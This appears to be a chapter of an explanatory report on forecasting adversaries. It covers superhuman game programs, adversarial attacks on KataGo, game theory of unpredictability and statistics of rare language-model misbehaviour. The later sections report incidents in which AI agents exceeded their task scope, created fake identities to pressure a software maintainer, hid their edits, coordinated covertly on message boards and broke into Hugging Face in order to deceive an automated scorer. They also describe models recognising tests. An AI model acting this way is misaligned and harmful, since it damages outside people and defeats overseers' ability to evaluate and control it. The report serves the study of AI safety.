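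The argument also depends on there being room to play better than people do. Any careful adult can draw at noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, because the game is simple enough for people to play perfectly. Arbital replies that every game takes place in the real world, and imagines a program that uses its computer's transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch the human player. This seems a fair point about systems with broad knowledge and some way of reaching the outside world, but a program that only plays noughts and crosses has neither. Even in the real world, a forecaster can rule out some methods. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who suggests using the laws of physics to do this. He also quotes another source's example from chemistry, that no agent, however clever, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals.

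Luck also helps the weaker side. A player with a 55% chance of winning each round wins a 99-round match 84% of the time. The winner is therefore harder to predict when one or two chance events decide a conflict than when the conflict is long. Still, a skilful adversary would presumably try to avoid gambling when it could win slowly.

The most awkward problem is that nobody can test a claim about an unnamed method. Whatever attacks a defender blocks, someone can answer that a superintelligence would use another. That may be true, but no experiment could show it to be false, and it doesn't help the defender decide what to protect first. People can test, at least in games, how large a head start superior skill can overcome.

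### Chess without a knight

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Leela Chess Zero, the engine from the look-ahead studies, had played more than a million such games online by December 2025.

At first, grandmasters could beat Leela Chess Zero when it played without a knight. In March 2024, David Navara won six fast games, lost two and drew two. In December, Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating, won one, lost six and drew seven. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the improvement to a new network trained specially for handicap games. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the new network also won an unofficial match against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses.

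Joel Benjamin, who had practised against Deep Blue before the 1997 match, did better at a slower pace. In January 2025, aged 60 and well below his peak rating, he beat Leela 4.5 to 3.5, as VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports. He had an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela replied almost instantly. He won the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which have long been a weakness of chess programs. He knew what kind of position Leela would handle badly, so he didn't need to foresee its moves.

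Leela, a chess engine, has done surprisingly well without a rook, which is normally worth more than a knight. In November 2025, 17 strong players, most of them young, played it at a club in Jerusalem with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Every human winner scored at least 97% on an automatic measure of accuracy, and one player who scored about 94% only drew. The post estimates that in slow games Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 if it gives up a rook, and with a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 if it gives up a knight.

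In blitz, where players have only a few minutes for the whole game, Leela can give up much more. At rook odds it scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters from the world's top 50. The post puts the difference between Leela's blitz and slow results at about 600 rating points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 97% in the usual Elo formula. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost to it 14 to 2 at knight odds and 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds. According to Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, he had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

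In a challenge in early 2026, Leela gave up its queen for only a knight, which is normally a reason to resign. The organisers offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Several grandmasters failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the top blitz players, succeeded, by 20 to 14. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that people needed more than 70 moves on average to win a game, and that Leela often aimed for blocked positions where its opponent would find it hard to win without giving back material.

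These reports come mainly from people who work on the project, and players may try less hard in online blitz than in a tournament. But the organisers in Jerusalem paid for wins and draws and could rule out cheating. It seems fairly safe to conclude that skill can make up for a missing rook against a good club player, and that the size of the handicap it can overcome depends heavily on how long the weaker player has to think.

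Leela can do worse when it looks further ahead, contrary to what a forecaster might expect. In Joshi (2025), *Search-contempt*, the ordinary search won 35% of its games without a queen when it examined 800 positions a move, but only 25% when it examined 20,000. A longer ordinary search concentrates more on the opponent's best replies. With a queen missing, nearly every move loses to those replies, so presumably the search no longer separates good traps from hopeless moves.

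Joshi's solution was to stop the search from improving the opponent's play. At each position where the opponent is to move, the search works normally for the first N visits. After that it keeps choosing replies in the same proportions:

P(reply a) = N(a) / N

N(a) is the number of those first visits that went to reply a. If three out of ten went to a blunder, the search keeps assuming a 30% chance of that blunder, however far it looks ahead. With this change, Leela won 58% of its games at 800 positions and 82% at 20,000. It beat weaker opponents by predicting their mistakes, which is a different skill from finding the best move. Predicting an opponent's mistakes can also work for the weaker player.

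### How amateurs' tricks beat KataGo

KataGo is a superhuman program for Go, in which players capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for a strategy that would beat KataGo without being good at Go. They trained a second program, the adversary, much as AlphaZero was trained, but against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because it was supposed to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it took the reply from KataGo's network. This required the researchers to run the network on any position, but they didn't need to see its parameters.

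An untrained adversary would have lost every game against a strong version of KataGo, so it began against early versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. It first learned to get KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

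They repeated the training against the patched version, and the new adversary found a much deeper flaw. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

The attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo simulated 4,096 continuations per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. Longer searches helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million continuations per move, which take over an hour even on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

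People could use the attack as well. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from records of the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games on a public server against a top-ranked KataGo bot with superhuman skill. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

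The adversary is a bad player, and amateurs beat it. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb is that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the forecaster and the system being forecast. In this case, a very weak program surprised a superhuman one.

### Defences that fixed the last attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions of this type. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 continuations per move, still by capturing a ring of stones.

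Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, after KataGo had received much more of the same training. A new adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 continuations a move. It used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing in a position where the rules then stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. Anyone who reasoned about that sacrifice as we reasoned about Deep Blue would have assumed that KataGo had found something clever. The developers added examples of the latest attacks to the training, but another ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 continuations a move.

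The researchers also alternated, for nine rounds, between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. With moderate search, each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversaries it had trained against more than 95% of the time. But the last adversary won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 continuations. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation spent on that version, won 81% at 512 continuations but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder.

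For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which combines information from the whole board more directly. The new program played at about the level of top professionals but lost 78% of its games against a ring attack, so the network's design doesn't seem to cause the weakness. They suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may settle on a way of judging groups of stones that no opponent challenges.

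Defending against any one known attack took little computation. In the arms race, finding new attacks to train against used 18 times as much computation as the defence. Tseng and colleagues think that training on enough different attacks might eventually work. They also found that people could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

### How far to trust the favourite

Elo ratings always make the player with the higher number the favourite, so they can't describe the cycle found with KataGo. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs who play normally.

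A rating summarizes a player's results against past opponents, and it still predicts results against similar opponents well. Someone who bets on KataGo against an ordinary professional should be as confident as before. But a high rating is a much weaker guide against an opponent who has searched for KataGo's weaknesses, so a forecaster should ask whether the opponent has had the chance to do so.

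The KataGo case also bears on the argument from unnamed methods. Many people had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. A Go player in 2021 could not have said how an amateur might beat it, but a way existed. If our failure to name a superintelligence's winning method is only weak evidence that it has none, then our failure to name a way of beating a superintelligence is also only weak evidence that there is none.

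The defeats of KataGo are less reassuring than they sound, because Wang and colleagues could play against it as often as they liked and lose without consequences, while KataGo never changed in response. People in a real conflict might get only one attempt. They might also have no copy of the system, although they could look for weaknesses in a similar one. The adversary trained only against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Human players who understood the ring attack had more success, and have used it to beat several programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

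A more general system might also soon correct this kind of flaw. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the ring attack. KataGo needed many training games to learn the same defence, and then lost to a ring of a slightly different shape.

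## Why an opponent that reacts is hard to predict

KataGo played the same way however often it was attacked. An adversary that reacts to forecasts, or deliberately acts at random, is harder to predict. Unlike Vingean uncertainty, this difficulty doesn't depend on the adversary being more skilled than the forecaster, and a very small game can show how it arises.

### Two sites and one guard

An attacker can strike one of two sites, worth 3 and 1, and a defender can guard only one of them. They choose at the same time. If the attacker strikes the unguarded site, it gains that site's value and the defender loses the same amount. If it strikes the guarded site, it gains nothing.

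Any fixed choice is bad for the defender once the attacker knows it. If the defender always guards the richer site, the attacker takes the poorer one and gains 1 every time. If the defender always guards the poorer site, it loses 3 every time. Suppose instead that it guards the richer site with probability d. Its expected loss is then

3 × (1 − d) if the attacker strikes the richer site
1 × d if the attacker strikes the poorer site

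As d rises, the first figure falls and the second grows, so the worst case is smallest where they are equal. Solving 3 − 3d = d gives d = 3/4, where both figures are 0.75.

The attacker can do a similar calculation. If it strikes the richer site with probability a, it expects a gain of 1 × (1 − a) when the defender guards the richer site and 3 × a when the defender guards the poorer one. Both equal 0.75 when a = 1/4. The attacker mostly strikes the poorer site because the defender mostly guards the richer one. When both play this way, the attacker takes the richer site with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 and the poorer one with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, so the defender's expected loss is 3 × 1/16 + 1 × 9/16 = 0.75.

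Both sides use mixed strategies that form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

The defender doesn't have to forecast anything, because it loses 0.75 on average whichever site the attacker strikes and however the attacker decides. The defender could even publish its program, since knowing the number 3/4 wouldn't raise the attacker's gain. But the draw itself has to be unpredictable. Many programs calculate their "random" numbers from a starting value, and an attacker who obtained that value could work out the next draw.

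The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's goal either, since the calculation uses only the defender's own losses. But it does need a complete list of the sites. A third site worth 0.5 would make no difference, because the defender could leave it open and lose less than 0.75 if it were struck. But if the defender overlooked a third site worth 2, it would lose 2 every time the attacker struck there. The guarantee also covers only the average loss, so a defender that couldn't survive losing 3 once can't rely on it.

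A good forecast would still be worth having. If the attacker carelessly struck the richer site half the time, a defender who always guarded it would lose only 0.5 on average. But an attacker who noticed would switch to the poorer site and gain 1 every time. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, write that a player who leaves the equilibrium to exploit an opponent becomes exploitable too, unless the player uses certain restricted methods.

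They also point out that the guarantee holds only for two players whose interests are directly opposed. In one game with more players, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If each player picks a point from a different equilibrium, they will probably not end up evenly spaced.

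### Pennies, ice cream and milk shakes

In the two-site game, both sides know what the sites are worth, so each can work out the other's probabilities. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, studied rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs and have to learn from experience. They proved that in some very simple games, at least one player never learns to predict the other, however long they play.

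One example is a game in which A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they don't. If the prize is always a dollar, each player should choose heads with probability one half. Each can then predict the other's probabilities but not the other's next choice.

Now suppose the prizes vary. If both choose heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both choose tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A chooses heads and B chooses tails, A buys B a coke, and if A chooses tails and B chooses heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes any of these.

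B has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds, and tails would be next. If A predicts tails, A will play tails to match. But if B is also good at predicting, B will foresee this and play heads, making A's prediction wrong. At least one prediction will be wrong whenever the predictions lead both players to a definite choice. Both can predict well only if at least one of them is about to choose at random and the other knows it.

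A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth exactly the same. Suppose B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127. B is then indifferent only if

0.127 u(buy cone) + 0.873 u(eat chips) = 0.127 u(drink coke) + 0.873 u(buy shake)

where u is the value B places on each outcome. If B likes chips even slightly more than this equation requires, B will play heads for certain. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories of ten rounds, so B's way of learning can produce at most about a million different forecasts at this point. B's tastes, on the other hand, could lie anywhere in a continuous range. The probability that they exactly fit one of those forecasts is zero.

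Foster and Young credit this kind of argument to the economist James Jordan, who applied it to players who care only about the current round. Players who care about the future are harder to deal with because they might use complicated conditional strategies and have more time to notice patterns.

Under certain conditions, the theorem also applies to two perfectly rational players who learn only from the actions they observe. They repeatedly play a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both to use all their actions with some probability. Before the first round, each payoff changes by a small random amount drawn from a continuous range, and each player sees only their own payoffs. If the range is small enough, then with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other's behavior.

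Learning to predict has a precise meaning here. If p_t is a player's forecast for round t and q_t is the probability with which the opponent really intends to act, the average squared error has to shrink to nothing as the number of rounds T grows:

(1/T) Σ (p_t − q_t)² → 0

A player can therefore make occasional bad forecasts and still count as having learned. A player who fails to learn also need not forecast badly every time. The published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* claims only that forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", although a working version of the paper described a bad prediction in almost every round.

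### Beliefs with a grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved a seemingly opposite result in 1993. Suppose each player starts with beliefs about which strategies the opponent might be using, and updates them as the game goes on. If each player's beliefs give the opponent's real strategy any positive probability, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, then with probability one the players will learn to predict each other.

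The two results are compatible, because in Foster and Young's games rational players' beliefs almost never contain that grain of truth. John Nachbar had already argued that the condition is hard to meet. Suppose that A and B each believe that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and consider every value from 0 to 1 possible. Each time a player updates these beliefs, one option looks at least slightly better, so the player chooses it for certain, and switches as the evidence changes. Neither plays heads with a fixed probability, so neither ever considered the other's true strategy.

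A forecaster can make the same mistake by assuming that an adversary has stable habits when it is adjusting to the forecaster.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers only prediction from an opponent's actions. A forecaster who could also read the opponent's payoffs and decision procedure, as researchers partly can with probes and interventions, might calculate its next choice. If both players knew all the payoffs, they would be back in the game with the dollar, where each can predict the other's probabilities. But if the opponent chooses by a truly random draw, a forecaster who reads its internals will learn only the odds of each choice.

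Perfect rationality is also a demanding assumption. Foster and Young's players switch from certain heads to certain tails over the smallest difference in value. A trained policy usually changes its probabilities more gradually, and some systems keep them fixed after training. Such systems are easier to learn about. If an attacker strikes the richer site with a fixed probability of 0.25, a forecaster who counts 100 attacks will typically estimate that probability to within about 0.04, since √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 0.043.

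Foster and Young extend their result to all finite games in which the uncertainty about payoffs follows a normal distribution. In that version, prediction fails with some positive probability, but that probability could be tiny, so the extension doesn't show that prediction often fails in conflicts generally.

An outside observer may predict play much better than the players do. In a learning rule called fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent will choose each action as often as in the past, and picks the best reply. The players may predict each other badly from round to round, but in games like matching pennies their average behaviour approaches the equilibrium. In the two-site game, an observer would eventually see the attacker strike the richer site in about a quarter of the rounds. An observer who knew the rule could usually predict the next target too, because each choice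 follows from the past rounds. These forecasts work because neither player is reacting to the observer. If the observer used them to help the defender, the attacker would have a reason to stop following the rule.

### How poker programs learned to bluff

Poker players have to be unpredictable because their actions can give away their cards. Suppose the pot holds 100, and a player who has either a winning hand or a worthless one can bet another 100. If she bets only with winning hands, her opponent will always fold, and she will never earn more than the pot. If a third of her bets are bluffs, an opponent who calls wins 200 one time in three and loses 100 two times in three, which averages zero. Knowing how often she bluffs therefore doesn't help the opponent decide whether to call.

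*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, reports that Libratus, a program for two-player poker, beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017. Its margin was 14.7 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per 100 hands, according to The Gradient's *Libratus*. The program computed an overall strategy for a simplified version of the game, then worked out more detailed strategies during play. It also reacted to its opponents, though mainly to protect itself. During the match, it used the professionals' play to find and repair potential weaknesses in its own strategy, according to PSC's *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science* (2017).

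Pluribus, from 2019, plays against five opponents at once and doesn't adapt to them. It learned by playing against copies of itself, at first choosing its actions at random. After a simulated hand, it reviewed its decisions and calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It added up these differences over many hands and chose the actions with higher totals more often.

The procedure has no rule about bluffing. If the simulated opponents fold too often, the program calculates that betting with a worthless hand would have earned more, so it starts bluffing. Once it bluffs too often, opponents do well by calling, and the bluffs begin to lose money.

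During a game, Pluribus calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding and balances its actions across all of them before acting on its real cards. When it looks ahead, it also allows each opponent to choose among four ways of continuing, including ones that lean towards folding, calling or raising, so that its plan doesn't depend on a single forecast of how they will play.

Over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. It was very probably the better player, but the size of its advantage is quite uncertain. It kept the same alias throughout the 12 days, so the professionals could track its habits. Carnegie Mellon University (2019) reports that Darren Elias, a professional who played against it in a second experiment, called its use of mixed strategies its major strength.

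With six players, Pluribus has no theoretical guarantee. Even in two-player poker, the guarantee applies to an exact equilibrium, which a program may only approximate. Brown and Sandholm note that AI systems beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but that people learned to beat the systems with more experience. They suggest this may be because the training methods weren't guaranteed to lead to an equilibrium.

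### Stratego against an opponent who could adapt

The strongest recent result comes from Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in the poker game that Libratus plays. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. The match took place in July 2025, and *Nature* published the study in its issue of 1 October 2026, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026).

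Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. He had three weeks to study it between games and earned extra money for each win or draw. Another former world champion considered this a large handicap for the program.

Ataraxos picks a new arrangement of its pieces at random for each game, using probabilities it learned in self-play. It also picks its moves at random, after a search adjusts their probabilities. During training, the researchers added a pressure towards varied play and gradually relaxed it. When they relaxed it too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became repetitive, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

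Nobody taught Ataraxos to bluff, but players who studied its games observed that it uses some bluffs less than people do, and others that people consider far too risky. They also found it hard to identify its pieces from its moves. Gabriele Farina, one of the developers, told MIT News that a person may become alarmed when a valuable piece is exposed, while Ataraxos doesn't overcorrect or give away its secrets (quoted in Infobae, *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia*, 2026).

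The word "bluff" may suggest too much about what goes on inside such a program. Guinness reports in *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* that the developers of DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind, thought the word might refer to mental states their program couldn't have.

DeepNash's results also show why it matters whether opponents can react. In 2022 it won 42 of 50 online games against people who didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to search for its weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. These players were also stronger than its online opponents, so the difference isn't all due to what they knew.

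Niemeijer had another chance to adapt in Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. He first lost to Ataraxos without its search by 26 to 21, with 3 draws. He then played 50 games against the version with search, which chose its arrangements the same way, and lost by 31 to 14, with 5 draws. He did worse in the second match, but against a stronger opponent, so he may still have learned something useful from the first. He also had far fewer attempts than the programs that beat KataGo had, so these matches don't show that Ataraxos lacks a weakness like KataGo's.

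Similar training has worked in a faster game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for a strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory, so a feint on one side can hide an attack on the other. The program's reward depended only on whether it won or lost, with an added incentive to keep its choices varied. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 to 67 and 32 to 18.

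Ataraxos has habits that a forecaster could use. For example, it surrounds its flag with bombs about two thirds of the time. An opponent who knows this can plan for the bombs, but will be wrong in about a third of games.

The program makes only limited use of forecasts. Its search tries out moves by using its own network to play both sides, which amounts to assuming that the opponent will play as the program would. A penalty normally keeps the final choice close to what the network would have done without search. When Sokota and colleagues removed that penalty, the program's rating fell from 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 it achieved with no search. They attribute the drop to the search fitting too closely to peculiarities of its own network that other opponents don't share.

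## From behaviour in tests to behaviour in the world

Stratego players learned how often Ataraxos surrounds its flag with bombs by looking at many of its games. Developers forecast how language models will behave in much the same way. They run a model many times on test tasks, count how often it does something worrying, and assume that the rate will be similar when people use it. They don't need to know the model's goal or its internals to do this. But the worst behaviour is usually rare, and tests can differ from real use in ways that change the rate.

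### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a model gets through 300 trials without misbehaving. If its true rate of misbehaviour were 1%, the chance of seeing no case in 300 independent trials would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. A forecaster who accepts that risk of error can rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. At a rate of 1%, a million uses would produce about 10,000 incidents.

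With 95% confidence, n clean trials rule out rates above roughly 3/n. To show that a model misbehaves less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million clean trials. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a set of 300 trials will come out clean 97% of the time, but a million uses will lead to about 100 incidents.

The calculation also assumes that each trial is sampled independently from the situations that will come up in use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, never attempted blackmail in the 180 runs described earlier, which would rule out rates above about 1.7% if that assumption held. But those runs used only six prompts, so they are weaker evidence of how the model would respond to a seventh than runs on 180 different prompts would have been.

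### Forecasting behaviour that the test didn't produce

Counting a trial as harmless leaves out how likely a harmful answer was. Two prompts may each get a harmless answer when tried once, even if one has a one in 50 chance of getting a harmful answer and the other a one in a billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt, or by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular harmful answer.

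Most of the risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will usually contain a worse one. To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues turn each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score increases with p. If ψ(n) is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n it rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

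ψ(n) ≈ A + B log n

The researchers fit A and B to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Between the two, −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the scores follow a straight line, −log p falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. It would be 3.1 at 10,000 prompts and 2.0 at 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 4.6% and 13%. A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts would then expect someone with 100,000 to have one that works about one time in eight.

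Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability that any single prompt, among as many as 90,000, would elicit the instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some must have missed badly. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer think a model is safer than it is.

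They also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such as instructions to act as a sales or medical assistant, and gave it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 0.05. The error was 0.14 on the questions where developers most need a forecast, those where no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above one half. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does in a real task.

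Even without a single bad prompt, small risks add up. The chance of at least one harmful answer from n prompts is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With a million prompts that each have a one in a million chance, this comes to about 63%.

This seems an improvement on counting. But the researchers checked it only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, and they drew the prompts for both from the same source. They did not study what happens when people start using a model differently.

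### When the test differs from real use

OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking was too low by a factor of about 21, mainly because its simulated setting differed from real use. A change of setting can matter even more. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models attack computer systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce the rate of such attacks by a factor of more than 100. A forecast that applied the rate from one setting to the other would have been badly wrong.

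A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Suppose it misbehaves with probability p when it takes a situation to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the measured rate will be

(1 − r)p

If the model recognises 80% of trials as tests (r = 80%), only about 60 of 300 clean trials are evidence about real situations, and the highest rate of the behaviour consistent with them rises from 1% to about 5%. If the model recognises every test, clean trials provide no such evidence, however many there are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided blackmail partly because it recognised a test, so its 180 clean runs are weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

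The sampling calculation treats each run as independent, but when agents interact, one that finds a shortcut may pass it on to others, so that incidents come in bursts. A developer who has tested agents one at a time may know how often an agent starts an incident but not how many others will join in.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

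In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, and edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone challenged it. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Unsanctioned actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, a standard 95% interval would put the underlying rate between about 4.5% and 14.4%. But the 8.2% average combines very different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so the remaining nine runs must have been Mythos runs. That is 9 of 43 runs for Mythos (21%), 1 of 35 for Sol (3%), and none of 44 for the other five models together. The underlying rate for those five could still be as high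 as about 7%.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages that offered to work with others on the same challenge and told them how to reuse accounts and material it had created. Later agents found and used these. According to AISI, the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity. The evidence is therefore closer to a few independent events than to ten, and the true uncertainty is wider than the interval.

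The 8.2% figure is a rough forecast for someone who repeats the same challenge with the same mix of models and the same settings, but it doesn't predict how often a customer's coding assistant will deceive a stranger. Mistakes in the instructions also led agents in a number of runs to wrongly believe that they couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. These mistakes can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted this way with correct instructions.

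AISI doesn't know when, or to what extent, the agent understood that its actions were real, and describes the evidence as mixed. An agent that mistakes the real world for a test could be more reckless than one that doesn't. If that happened here, the rate might overstate how often these models would act this way knowingly, but the effect on the maintainer would have been the same.

The rate at which one model misbehaves in tests may not hold for its successor. In September, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

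### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The first signs had appeared in training two months earlier. On 12 May, according to OpenAI, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it. Others found such notes the next day and began to write their own, which gave them an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team noticed both this and the messages.

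On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using such a board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of it. The company replaced the service, erasing the messages in the process, and resumed testing on 7 July. Leaders responsible for security incidents had not yet understood how important the communication between agents was.

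OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the evaluation group METR produced with Redwood Research, reconstructs what they did next. About 95% of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release, and most of the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

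Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help on a new message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Each task required an agent to retrieve a secret code, or flag, as proof that its attack had worked. Within hours, agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have earned a perfect score by submitting those flags. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, which led them to expect that the automated scorer would also read the record of each run to check whether the agent had obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI hadn't included that check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive it.

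In one of these projects, agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records from other ExploitGym runs. They got into some users' accounts on 10 July and into the company's own systems on 11 July. By that afternoon, most of the agents active on the board were taking part, about 700 in all.

Early on 12 July, many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and made its role public on 21 July.

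### How investigators inferred the motive

METR and Redwood concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer. Fortune (2026), however, had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also says that they tried to cheat by finding solutions.

Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. Since many transcripts were millions of tokens long, the investigators had other AI agents read most of them.

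The reading agents examined 100 participants that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals, and recorded every reason each one gave. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer's code or in how the scorer worked, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in access to computers or accounts. When the agents had to pick one main motive for each participant, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

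The circumstances support the same conclusion. Many participants were confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so they had little reason to search for one. They already had the flags, but they thought they lacked a way to make a flag look honestly earned, and for that they needed to know how the scorer worked.

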